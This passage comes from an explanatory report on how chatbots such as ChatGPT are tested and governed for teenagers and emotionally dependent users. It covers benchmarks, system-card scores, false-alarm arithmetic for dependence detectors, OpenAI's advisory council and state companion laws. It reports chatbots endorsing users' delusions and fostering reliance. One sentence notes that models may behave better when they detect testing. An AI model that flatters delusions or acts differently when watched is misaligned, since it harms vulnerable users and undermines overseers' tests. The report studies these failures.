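Some of the Institute's other examples are weaker. It objects to "I understand", "that sounds upsetting" and "I'm concerned" in conversations about mental health, and asks OpenAI to remove language that implies feelings even there. The request matches the wording of OpenAI's rule, but a reply to a frightened 13-year-old without any such phrases could sound cold.

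Another result is more telling because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a polite phrase. ChatGPT reliably suggested telling a trusted adult when the danger came from a stranger online or an aggressive brother. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT, such as a crush on it or a wish to talk all night. The second situation matters most for Maya, who has nobody else to talk to.

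The testers assessed only ChatGPT's default style, but teenagers can change the settings to make it warmer and more enthusiastic, as Torney and Radesky had pointed out. This could matter a good deal, because warmth was what made adults more attached in Kirk and colleagues' trial. How a warmer style would affect a 14-year-old is still unknown.

### Simulated users

A team of human testers cannot hold thousands of long conversations, so *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the user. The study collected 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusion. An AI model then recombined features of these cases into 30 invented people, each with a background, vulnerabilities and a false belief. Some believed that the AI was conscious or godlike, some believed that they had a spiritual mission, and others had delusions tied to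 emotional dependence on the AI.

Every conversation lasted 16 turns, and the simulated user's condition got steadily worse. On the basic schedule, the user chatted casually for four turns, described mild troubles for four and was struggling to function for the next four. In the last four, the user talked about suicide or about harming themselves or someone else. Two other schedules kept the user longer in the mild or the moderate stage. The researchers also ran each simulated user through a matching set of conversations with the same distress but no delusion, so that a difference between the two sets would be mostly due to the delusion. Another AI model graded the replies in all 4,200 conversations. Its grades agreed well with those of human annotators on safety, but only moderately on empathy.

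The six chatbots differed in how often they endorsed a delusion, at least partly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, did so in 53–61%. When the conversation contained no delusion, every model's rate was below 6%.

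The weaker models failed because they recognised the user's distress but stopped acting on it when a delusion was present. When the researchers had them rate the distress before replying, they recognised it almost as often with a delusion as without one. But in the last and most dangerous stage, on the basic schedule, OLMo-3-7B pointed the user towards help in 37% of replies without a delusion and 8% with one. It would have passed a test that only measured whether a model can recognise distress.

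Aquilina and colleagues think that the longer a chatbot goes along with a user's story, the harder it is for the chatbot to break with it. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of accepting the user's premises were associated with fewer offers of help, while in the others they were associated with slightly more. This correlation may arise partly because weak models are more likely to accept the premises and less likely to offer help. If Aquilina and colleagues are right, a tester who opens a new chat and types one alarming message will get a better reply than a real user would get late in a long conversation.

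Having a model assess the user's distress before each reply made it less likely to assist harm in ordinary conversations, but not in delusional ones. Having the model check for delusion and then write itself advice on how to reply helped more. This method depends on the model recognising a delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from people who were distressed but not delusional.

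GPT-5.5's good result does not show that ChatGPT meets a standard. The researchers tested the models with minimal instructions and their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The sixteen-turn test conversations were also short compared with the real cases, some of which went on for a very long time. Because the users were simulated, the method can test how a chatbot behaves but cannot measure its effects on people, such as whether it makes them lonelier.

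Most of the benchmarks that Aquilina and colleagues describe concern crises. VERA-MH, from 2026, also uses invented people in long conversations, and CRADLE Bench, from the same year, tests whether models detect crises that clinicians have marked. SAFE-Teen is closer to Maya's case because its criteria cover emotional dependence. None of these benchmarks measures whether a lonely teenager has more friends months later.

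### OpenAI's tests of its own models

OpenAI published its first tests specifically for under-18s in August 2026, in the GPT-5.6 system card. The tests use difficult examples drawn from real conversations, and a reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies for teenagers disallow. OpenAI doesn't mention emotional reliance when it describes the test examples, but it includes emotional reliance in its published scores.

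| Topic | Previous default model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

OpenAI's score of 98.7% on self-harm can be compatible with the Institute's finding that ChatGPT missed a quarter of warranted referrals, because a reply can avoid everything forbidden and still fail to mention a hotline. The Institute also found that ChatGPT rarely assisted self-harm, so the two sets of results mostly agree about what ChatGPT refuses to do. OpenAI's score does not show how often ChatGPT takes helpful steps, such as making a referral.

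The score for emotional reliance has the same weakness. If OpenAI's graders do not count "You don't have to stop talking to me" as a violation, a model could use that line repeatedly and still get full marks. The card also mentions gains on two topics while reporting no statistically significant differences between the models. It gives no sample sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether the rise from 63.5% to 80.8% on eating disorders is more than chance.

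According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's next major model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six topics, with teen protections switched on. The tests have since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on the same day as the Institute's assessment, has sections on under-18 tests, simulated users and the MentalHealthBench benchmark.

OpenAI also uses simulated users, and one of those results was bad. In the August card, the share of acceptable replies in adversarial conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If bad replies were spread evenly, the chance of getting at least one in a conversation with ten replies would rise from about 28% to 65%. In practice, bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so both figures are likely too high.

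OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tested the model with real users, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. Both results can be correct. In an earlier system card, OpenAI explains that its offline tests are close to a worst case and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Few real conversations are like that, so the model could do worse in those few without noticeably changing the average. People in very long, dark conversations are among those a safety standard most needs to protect, so a good average shouldn't be treated as proof that the model meets the standard.

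A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. The GPT-6 Astra card lists awareness of being tested among the limits of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its authority. The same problem could affect tests that use stylised imaginary teenagers, if the model can tell them from real ones.

### Slow patterns

Suppose a tester checks each of ChatGPT's replies to Maya over ten evenings. Every reply may pass on its own, even if the chatbot has never asked whether she has told her aunt. A test that starts a new chat for each prompt cannot detect that failure. The tester would have to use the same account for all ten days, with memory on, and judge the conversations as a whole.

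The app's break reminders have a similar weakness, because they seem to depend on the length of a single chat, while a parent would care about the total time spent chatting in an evening. The Youth AI Safety Institute saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours on ChatGPT but kept opening new chats saw none.

Testing the whole product also reveals behavior that testing the model alone would miss. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT prompted a tester posing as a teenager to rate it on the App Store. In another conversation, a tester described hearing voices after four nights without sleep, and ChatGPT prompted her to choose which of two replies she preferred.

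Automatic detection of patterns that develop slowly looks possible, within limits. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether freely available language models could find their 14 signs of overreliance in donated chats, and at least one set-up detected 12 of them satisfactorily. They are unsure how well this would generalize for signs that appeared in only a few people. Compulsive return, the sign that matters most, appeared in only one message, which is too few to test a detector properly.

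### What monitoring real use would take

To find out whether real users are becoming overreliant, a company would have to link each user's conversations over weeks or months. It would need a definition of overreliance precise enough for software to apply, and people to check a sample of the results. It would also need information from outside the chats, such as whether Owen still phones his brother.

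The simplest way to get that information is to ask users. OpenAI already compares models in experiments with real users, but the August card reports only whether undesirable replies increased. In the same experiments, OpenAI could ask adults who agree to take part how lonely they are, once at the start and again three months later. Because people would get one version or the other at random, their answers would be much better evidence than a count of worrying messages.

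Studying real chats poses a serious privacy risk, since many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. To limit this risk, Nguyen and colleagues used only chats that people chose to donate, ran their models on their own machines so that no outside AI company received the text, and paraphrased every excerpt they published. But many people in the original survey declined to donate, and 37 of those who agreed sent only screenshots.

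A company could analyse everyone's chats automatically, keep a weekly score instead of the text, and publish only totals. That is better than storing transcripts for staff to read, but a score that marks someone as lonely and dependent is itself sensitive. An advertiser would find it useful, and an opposing lawyer in a custody case might too. Users would need good reason to believe that the company wouldn't use the scores for anything else, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT uses teenagers' conversations for training by default. For minors, asking a parent's permission to study chats about the child's feelings would also reveal that the chats exist.

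### Seven false alarms for every true one

Even an excellent detector would usually be wrong about the people it flagged. Suppose a chatbot has one billion weekly users, roughly what OpenAI claims for ChatGPT, and 0.15% of them have a real problem with emotional reliance. That percentage is OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of heightened attachment, used here only for illustration. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the people with a problem and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

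There are 1.5 million people with a problem, and the detector finds 1,425,000 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998.5 million, which is 9,985,000 people. So about 1.4 million flags are right and 10 million are wrong, and only one flagged person in eight has the problem. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of users with the problem, *s* is the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. For half the flags to be right in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unaffected person in 700.

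The same detector does much better in a group where the problem is common.

| Share of the group with the problem | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|
| 0.15% | 12% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 5% | 83% |

A company could therefore first identify people at higher risk, such as those who have told the chatbot that they have nobody else, and run the detector only on them. This approach would miss anyone outside that group.

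Checking twice also helps. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 93% of the people flagged both times would have the problem. But the mistakes would often be related. For example, both checks would wrongly flag a novelist who spends weeks writing about a love affair between a woman and her computer.

A company also can't easily have people check every flag. Checking 11.4 million flags at five minutes each would take nearly 24,000 full-time reviewers. A company that wants a person to review every case before it contacts a parent has to set its threshold far higher, and will then miss more teenagers who needed help. That may be partly why the Institute's testers received so few alerts, although only OpenAI could say.

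With seven false alarms for every true one, a rough rule is that an automatic response is worth making only if it helps each person who has the problem more than seven times as much as it harms each person who doesn't. Asking a gentle question or mentioning other people who might help easily meets that standard, while locking an account would almost certainly fail it.

Suicide is different because the possible benefit of stepping in is so large. It can be right to offer a hotline even when the chance of danger is well below one in eight, since an unnecessary offer only briefly irritates most people. Unnecessary offers can still do some harm, as the needless referrals over ADHD suggest. Telling a parent can do far more harm, particularly in a violent home, so it needs much stronger evidence than a flag.

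Asking the person is usually the easiest way to get stronger evidence, so the loss of follow-up questions from ChatGPT's crisis replies looks like a mistake. If a detector flags Maya on the tenth evening, the chatbot can ask whether anyone else knows about the lunches, instead of ignoring the flag or alerting her parents. It can drop the subject if she says that her aunt knows and that they are having dinner on Sunday. If she says she has been thinking about dying, her answer is stronger evidence than the flag, so it no longer matters that seven in eight flags are wrong.

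## Can a council appointed by the company set the standard?

Deciding how many false alarms to accept for each teenager helped is partly a question of values, and so is choosing between the two replies to Maya. OpenAI makes these choices itself, with advice from outsiders it picked. Its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has existed since October 2025, and at least one serious disagreement between the council and the company has become public.

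### From informal advice to a council

OpenAI consulted many of the council's members before the council existed. In August 2025, the company said it was assembling a group of outside advisers on mental health, young people's development and how people use computers. It repeated this in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. By September, OpenAI planned a council to help shape safeguards, including future parental controls, according to *OpenAI's mental health roadmap* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

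Early on, OpenAI asked individual experts for practical advice about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The company says their comments influenced the tone of the alerts, which it wanted to sound caring and respectful.

OpenAI formally launched the council on 14 October with *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The members had met OpenAI's teams in person the week before. Their role is to advise the company, raise questions and help it work out what a healthy interaction with AI is for people of any age. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and meetings, and said it remains responsible for its own decisions.

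Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named eight members at the launch. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six.

| Member at launch | Main work | Listed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Young people's social media use and mental health | Yes |
| Mathilde Cerioli | AI and children's development | Yes |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Online technology and mental health | Yes |
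| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Emotional well-being and digital games for mental health | Yes |
| Sara Johansen | Digital mental health care | No |
| David Mohr | Technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety | Yes |
| Andrew Przybylski | Psychological effects of technology | No |
| Robert K. Ross | Public health and paediatrics | Yes |

The page doesn't mention that anyone has left. Johansen now works for OpenAI, whose *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quotes her as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. That probably explains why she is no longer on the council, though OpenAI doesn't make the connection. OpenAI also gives no reason for Przybylski's absence, which could be as ordinary as a lack of time.

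None of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that more than forty experts had called for that kind of expertise a month earlier. OpenAI did seek it elsewhere, by hosting a two-day workshop on suicide prevention and self-injury run by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with researchers and charities. A specialist would still have been useful on the council, because one of the first things OpenAI asked its future members about was how to alert parents to a teenager in distress.

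### What the council has produced

OpenAI said at the launch that it would share the results of the work. The council does not seem to have published a report, a recommendation or minutes under its own name, so the public hears about it mainly from OpenAI.

The product most clearly linked to the council is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026. An adult user names someone they trust, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat.

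OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the council and OpenAI's physician network informed the work, and in it De Choudhury calls the feature encouraging. It is hard to tell what the council added. Seven weeks before the council's launch, OpenAI had already said it was considering letting people ask ChatGPT to reach a chosen contact in severe cases. The council may have improved the details, such as leaving out transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't say which ideas came from whom.

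### The plan for erotic chats

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had been careful because of concerns about mental health, but could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Critics objected at once, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes his reply as defiant. According to Fortune (2025), Altman compared the plan to how society treats R-rated films and said that teenagers would get new limits at the same time.

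The rest of the story comes largely from two newspapers that relied on unnamed sources. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had not warned his staff about the post. Some were frustrated, particularly because the company had presented its well-being advisers the same day.

OpenAI missed the December date. In January 2026 it briefed the council on what it now called "adult mode", and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council may not have held a formal vote. The Decoder writes at one point that it "voted",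 but its fuller account describes only unanimous objections.

By then OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. Work continued for about two months. In early March the company postponed the launch again, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. Business Today (2026) says an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that the model was "on hold". *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reports that the company had nothing to add when the news agency AFP asked for more.

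| Matter | Reported from unnamed sources | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Text only at launch, with no erotic images, voice or video | It would write smut, as opposed to pornography |
| The council's advice | Unanimous opposition in January | Apparently nothing in public |
| Age prediction | About 12% of minors taken for adults at one stage | Its accuracy matches industry standards, and no system is foolproof |
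| The delay in early March | Staff worried about compulsive use and increasingly extreme content | Other work mattered to more users |
| The indefinite hold | Objections from staff and investors, and trouble with training | It wanted long-term research first |

The first three rows draw on the Journal's reporting as summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The article's "group of eight" may be the council's size at launch, so it is uncertain whether all eight were still members in January.

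### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

The council's advice did not stop the plan at the time. By late March several other things had gone wrong, and any of them might have been enough to stop it.

One reason was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found this harder to reverse than they expected. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also wrote scenes involving incest and bestiality, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This explains a delay better than it explains giving up, because the engineers might have solved the problem with more time.

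Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". In The Next Web's judgement, this objection may have been decisive, which fits OpenAI's other decisions at the time. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, and told the Financial Times that it wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on tools such as coding assistants (Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*). It was closing products to save money and attention, so it had reason to drop a risky one without a council's advice.

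Staff objected as well. Some could not see how erotica served the company's mission. One senior employee left over the plan and told the newspaper that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to staff and investors and does not mention the council.

OpenAI's stated reason resembles the council's first argument. OpenAI said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and attachment to AI. But employees had raised the same worry, and the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. That week it listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business.

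The council may have had more influence once its advice leaked. The Journal's story came out between the March delay and the indefinite hold, and "sexy suicide coach" was soon in the headlines. Investors who already feared for the company's reputation almost certainly saw it. This is a guess based on timing, and nobody involved has confirmed it. Still, the council was probably a minor cause of the hold, and would probably have been a smaller one if its objections had stayed private.

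Whether the council was right is a separate question. Its prediction that minors would get access was hard to dispute, given the error rate. Its prediction about dependence is plausible but untested. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer chatbots made adults more attached, but the trial did not involve erotica. Even good evidence of risk would not settle how much risk a willing adult such as Owen should be allowed to take.

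### Where such councils go wrong

The obvious problem is that a company can choose council members who will agree with it. The January meeting is good evidence that OpenAI did not do this, or tried and failed. A subtler effect is more likely, in which researchers who think that chatbots should not talk to lonely people at all are less likely to be invited or to accept. A council can then be frank about particular features without questioning the product.

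The company also decides which kinds of expertise the council includes. OpenAI wants a definition that covers all ages, but none of the six biographies on its page mentions work with older people, while several mention children or teenagers. The list also doesn't include a philosopher, a teacher or anyone chosen to speak for users. These gaps matter because the council's first discussions included what well-being is, which isn't purely a clinical question.

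Money is harder to assess, because OpenAI's page doesn't say whether it pays the members. Paid advice can still be useful, and an unpaid council favours people whose employers can spare them the time. How much a member would lose by annoying the company matters more than whether she is paid. For a professor, the fee may be trivial, while access to ChatGPT data or a grant for her laboratory could shape years of research. The prospect of a job matters too. Johansen's move to OpenAI may be very good for its users, since someone with her background now works on the policies every day, but it also shows other members that the company might employ them.

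Outside the council, OpenAI is also working with the American Psychological Association on resources for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, including guidance on recognising overreliance. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, praised the thinking behind Trusted Contact in OpenAI's announcement. The association issued two of the more demanding advisories on chatbots in 2025, and it may well go on criticising the company. But anyone relying on its next advisory should know about the partnership and whether money changes hands. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention payment.

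Confidentiality is useful because a company won't show council members an unreleased product, or data about suicidal users, if they might talk about it publicly. But when the council's advice is also secret, the public can't tell whether the company followed it, and members may be unable to object if the company describes their views selectively.

If the company sets the agenda, even a council with a broad remit can end up considering only a narrow set of questions. OpenAI asked its advisers which parental controls to build first. It could also have asked the less comfortable question of whether to let 13-year-olds use ChatGPT before those controls existed. The members could give their views on adult mode, but the company had already made its decision.

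OpenAI also doesn't have to follow the council's advice. This is a weakness, but a veto alone would not fix it. OpenAI can be sued, regulated and abandoned by its customers, while the council's members answer to nobody. If their approval settled the matter, the company could tell a court or a grieving family that the experts had signed off. OpenAI's statement that it remains responsible is therefore welcome, as long as the company doesn't use it as an excuse to ignore advice without explanation.

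Finally, the council can help protect the company's reputation, even if every member is sincere. In February 2026, OpenAI mentioned its work with the council on the same page as an update on the lawsuits over users' mental health. The company may have combined the two for convenience, but readers see the reassuring material about the council before the update on the lawsuits.

Praise from one member is weak evidence of what the whole council thinks. Suppose each of six members independently has a 30% chance of liking a feature enough to praise it in public. The chance that at least one will praise it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A company that asked all six could therefore usually find a favorable quotation, even if most of them would not praise the feature. OpenAI's announcement would look the same whether or not De Choudhury's colleagues agreed with her about Trusted Contact, though there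 is no reason to think they disagreed or to doubt that she meant what she said.

### What such councils do well

An outside tester usually sees a product after the company has built it. By the time the Youth AI Safety Institute could report that parental alerts were slow or missing, families were relying on them. An adviser who sees a draft can point out, while the design is still easy to change, that an alert would frighten a parent or go to a violent father.

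A council can also work with information that nobody outside the company has. Only OpenAI knows how often teenagers in crisis see a hotline, and it can share that figure much more easily with six people under a confidentiality agreement than with the public. OpenAI has not said that the council sees such data. If it doesn't, the company is missing one of the main benefits of having a council.

Engineers may also miss problems they don't know exist, such as reassurance that can worsen obsessive-compulsive disorder. They could hire a consultant to answer specific questions, but a council that meets regularly to discuss a product may notice problems nobody asked about.

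Outsiders can also be franker than employees, because their main job is elsewhere. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, describes a Journal report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who opposed adult mode. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Her opposition may have had nothing to do with her dismissal. But an employee who reads such a story may hesitate to oppose the next product, while a professor at Northwestern has less to fear.

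OpenAI would probably get most of these benefits from private advisers. A named council also makes people trust the product more, so in return OpenAI should let them see some of the council's advice.

### Google, Axon and Meta

Companies have set up such bodies before, with very different powers. In March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. The council never met, so we can't judge how good its advice would have been. But its end shows how weak a company-appointed body's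 position is when the company alone chooses the members and can dissolve it at any time.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, offers a closer parallel to adult mode. Its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras in 2019, and the company agreed. In 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project.

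Axon's board had no more formal power than OpenAI's council, but it published its advice and its members resigned publicly. Both companies went ahead despite their advisers' objections and later stopped, and outsiders could see why much more easily at Axon. However, members can resign only once, and their resignation removes the people who were willing to object.

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has much more power but decides a much narrower question, whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board also makes wider recommendations, which Meta can reject but must answer publicly. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members. It also put an initial $130 million into a trust that funds the board, so Meta cannot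 stop members' pay over a ruling it dislikes.

In its best-known case, the board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump in January 2021 but found that the company should not have made the suspension indefinite. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Yet the company had declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could criticise the change as hasty but not reverse it.

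This arrangement would be hard to copy for chatbots. A post stays the same while the board considers it, but ChatGPT writes a new reply every time, so a ruling on one reply to Maya would change nothing unless OpenAI turned it into a general rule. The trust and the duty to answer are the parts worth copying, since neither depends on judging single posts.

### Testing the council's independence

OpenAI has written detailed rules for another group of outsiders, the four research organisations it let work inside the company in November 2026 to assess its models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The assessors can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI also says its Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which helps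 it review and communicate new results, is independent. It does not describe the Expert Council as independent on the council's launch page.

It is more useful to ask what the council's members can do when they disagree with the company, and what an outsider could see, than to rely on a label, which would prove little.

| Test | What is known about the Expert Council | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone outside the company choose members? | OpenAI assembled the first group itself | Not met |
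| Does the company explain departures? | Two names disappeared from the list without comment | Not met |
| Are pay, grants and rules on later jobs public? | The launch page mentions none of them | Not met |
| Can members choose their own topics? | They can "pose questions", but the page gives them no right to an answer | Unclear |
| Do they see internal data? | OpenAI promises check-ins and does not mention data | Unclear |
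| Do they hear about a product before the company decides? | Yes for parental controls, but apparently not for adult mode | Partly met |
| Can they publish advice the company dislikes? | The public learned of their objections to adult mode from a newspaper | No sign of it |
| Must the company answer when it rejects advice? | OpenAI has announced no such duty | Not met |
| Does the council survive a disagreement? | OpenAI was still citing it in May 2026 | Met so far |

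Some of these rights may exist in agreements that OpenAI has not published. Unpublished rights would still protect the members, but they would give parents no reason to trust the result. The last test matters more than it may seem, because OpenAI kept its council after a unanimous and embarrassing objection, while Google's council ended before it could make one.

Given this record, the Expert Council can improve a standard but has a weak claim to set one. Even if it passed every test, its members' expertise would help them judge which replies tend to make people dependent, but would not qualify them more than anyone else to decide how much dependence an adult should be free to choose.

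The easiest improvement would be to publish the council's advice. The council could write a page or two on each major change that affects users' well-being, and OpenAI could publish it with its response when the change goes live. If the council thought that ChatGPT should mention Maya's aunt by the third evening and OpenAI preferred to wait until the tenth, parents could read both arguments, and researchers could test which timing works better.

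## Who else could set the standard, and could it be made binding?

Publishing the Expert Council's advice would let parents see OpenAI's reasons, but OpenAI would still pick the advisers and decide whether to follow their advice. Academic researchers, governments and groups that rate chatbots could also set the standard. They differ in who chooses their experts, who funds them, what data they see and what happens to a company that doesn't meet the standard. Governments have the most power over companies because they can fine them for breaking a rule or let users sue.

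### An independent rater with industry money

In May 2026, Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tested ChatGPT for Teens. The Institute models its approach on crash-test ratings for cars. Common Sense Media (2026) says it will set standards, test the products children use most, publish the results and release tests that developers can run themselves. The Institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to CNN.

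Some of that money comes from Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* says that some funders make products the Institute tests, but that the Institute alone is responsible for its standards and results. Nobody who currently works for a funder or partner organisation can sit on the Institute's board of advisers, which includes two paediatricians and a former head of AI at Apple. OpenAI has published much less about conflicts of interest on its Expert Council.

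The Institute's ratings are better evidence of its independence than its policies are. Common Sense had already rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Five months after the Institute announced the OpenAI Foundation's support, it gave ChatGPT its worst rating for teenagers. Funding could still affect less visible choices, such as which product to test next. The launch announcement doesn't include how much each funder gives, so outsiders can't tell how much the Institute depends on any one of them.

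The parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has other ties to OpenAI. In January 2024 the two agreed to work together on AI guidelines and education (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024). In January 2026 they merged two competing California ballot initiatives into one, which would have required age checks and barred companies from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The organisation also sponsors its own bills. These roles put it in an awkward position as a rater, since a harsh rating helps its case for new laws, while a mild one helps a company it has campaigned with.

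The Institute cannot force a company to change anything, though a company that fails its tests gets bad publicity. It also sees only what a test account shows. Crash ratings work partly because a car stays much the same for years and buyers compare several before paying for one. By contrast, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models during the Institute's testing, and a 13-year-old is unlikely to look up a safety rating before opening a free app.

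A second rater would help, especially one with different funders. The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2025) is working with the psychiatrist John Torous to develop benchmarks for how AI tools respond to people seeking mental-health support. If both groups found the same fault in a chatbot, it would be harder for a company to blame the test.

### What researchers agreed at Chapel Hill

Academics have a stronger claim to say how to measure dependence. Many of them met on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina, at the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition, and its backers include Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, the Center for Humane Technology and Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children. Fairplay (2026) announced the project in February as the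 AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. Dropping "Harms" was probably wise, because the old name could have made people doubt the coalition if it reported benefits.

More than 75 academics from 45 universities were due to attend the conference, which was by invitation only. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), which summarises the coalition's release, they agreed on seven areas that urgently need research:

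- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking and learning
- relationships and attachment
- emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency, including "addictive-like" use
- how people find and judge information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also agreed to share research infrastructure, keep a review of the evidence up to date, and help research teams find funding. Policy, legal and public health groups promised to work with psychologists on ways to test chatbots for safety.

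The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes a list of things to find out that is broad enough to include nearly every question about chatbots and the mind. The agenda doesn't specify how much reliance is too much, or how a company's chatbot should answer Maya on the tenth evening.

The coalition also combines research with campaigning. It describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and it plans to help research teams and policy groups with public relations. A speaker from the Future of Life Institute told the conference that "we are in a public health emergency". She may be right, but a researcher who finds an average effect near zero, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial, might wonder how welcome that result would be. The coalition could reassure people by having its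 members register their studies in advance and publish every result.

It is also collecting anonymous stories from adults whose behaviour, mood or relationships changed significantly after prolonged use of AI. The stories could reveal harms that nobody has thought to test for, but not how common those harms are, because the collection leaves out people whose lives stayed the same.

Other expert groups have reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, a World Health Organization workshop of more than 30 specialists recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat generative AI use as a public mental health concern. According to SmarterArticles, the workshop wanted the response to cover general assistants as well as mental health products, and to include tracking of long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. That July, a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* led by Jake Linardon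 of Deakin University criticized research on AI in mental health care as fragmented and its standards as inconsistent.

All these researchers lack data from inside the companies. Torous told a congressional hearing that companies need incentives to share information securely with regulators and researchers, according to Harvard Medicine. Without that data, researchers depend on donated chats and on trials they can afford to run themselves.

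### What California and New York require

New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California followed in October with SB 243. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion | A system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs | A system that remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters |
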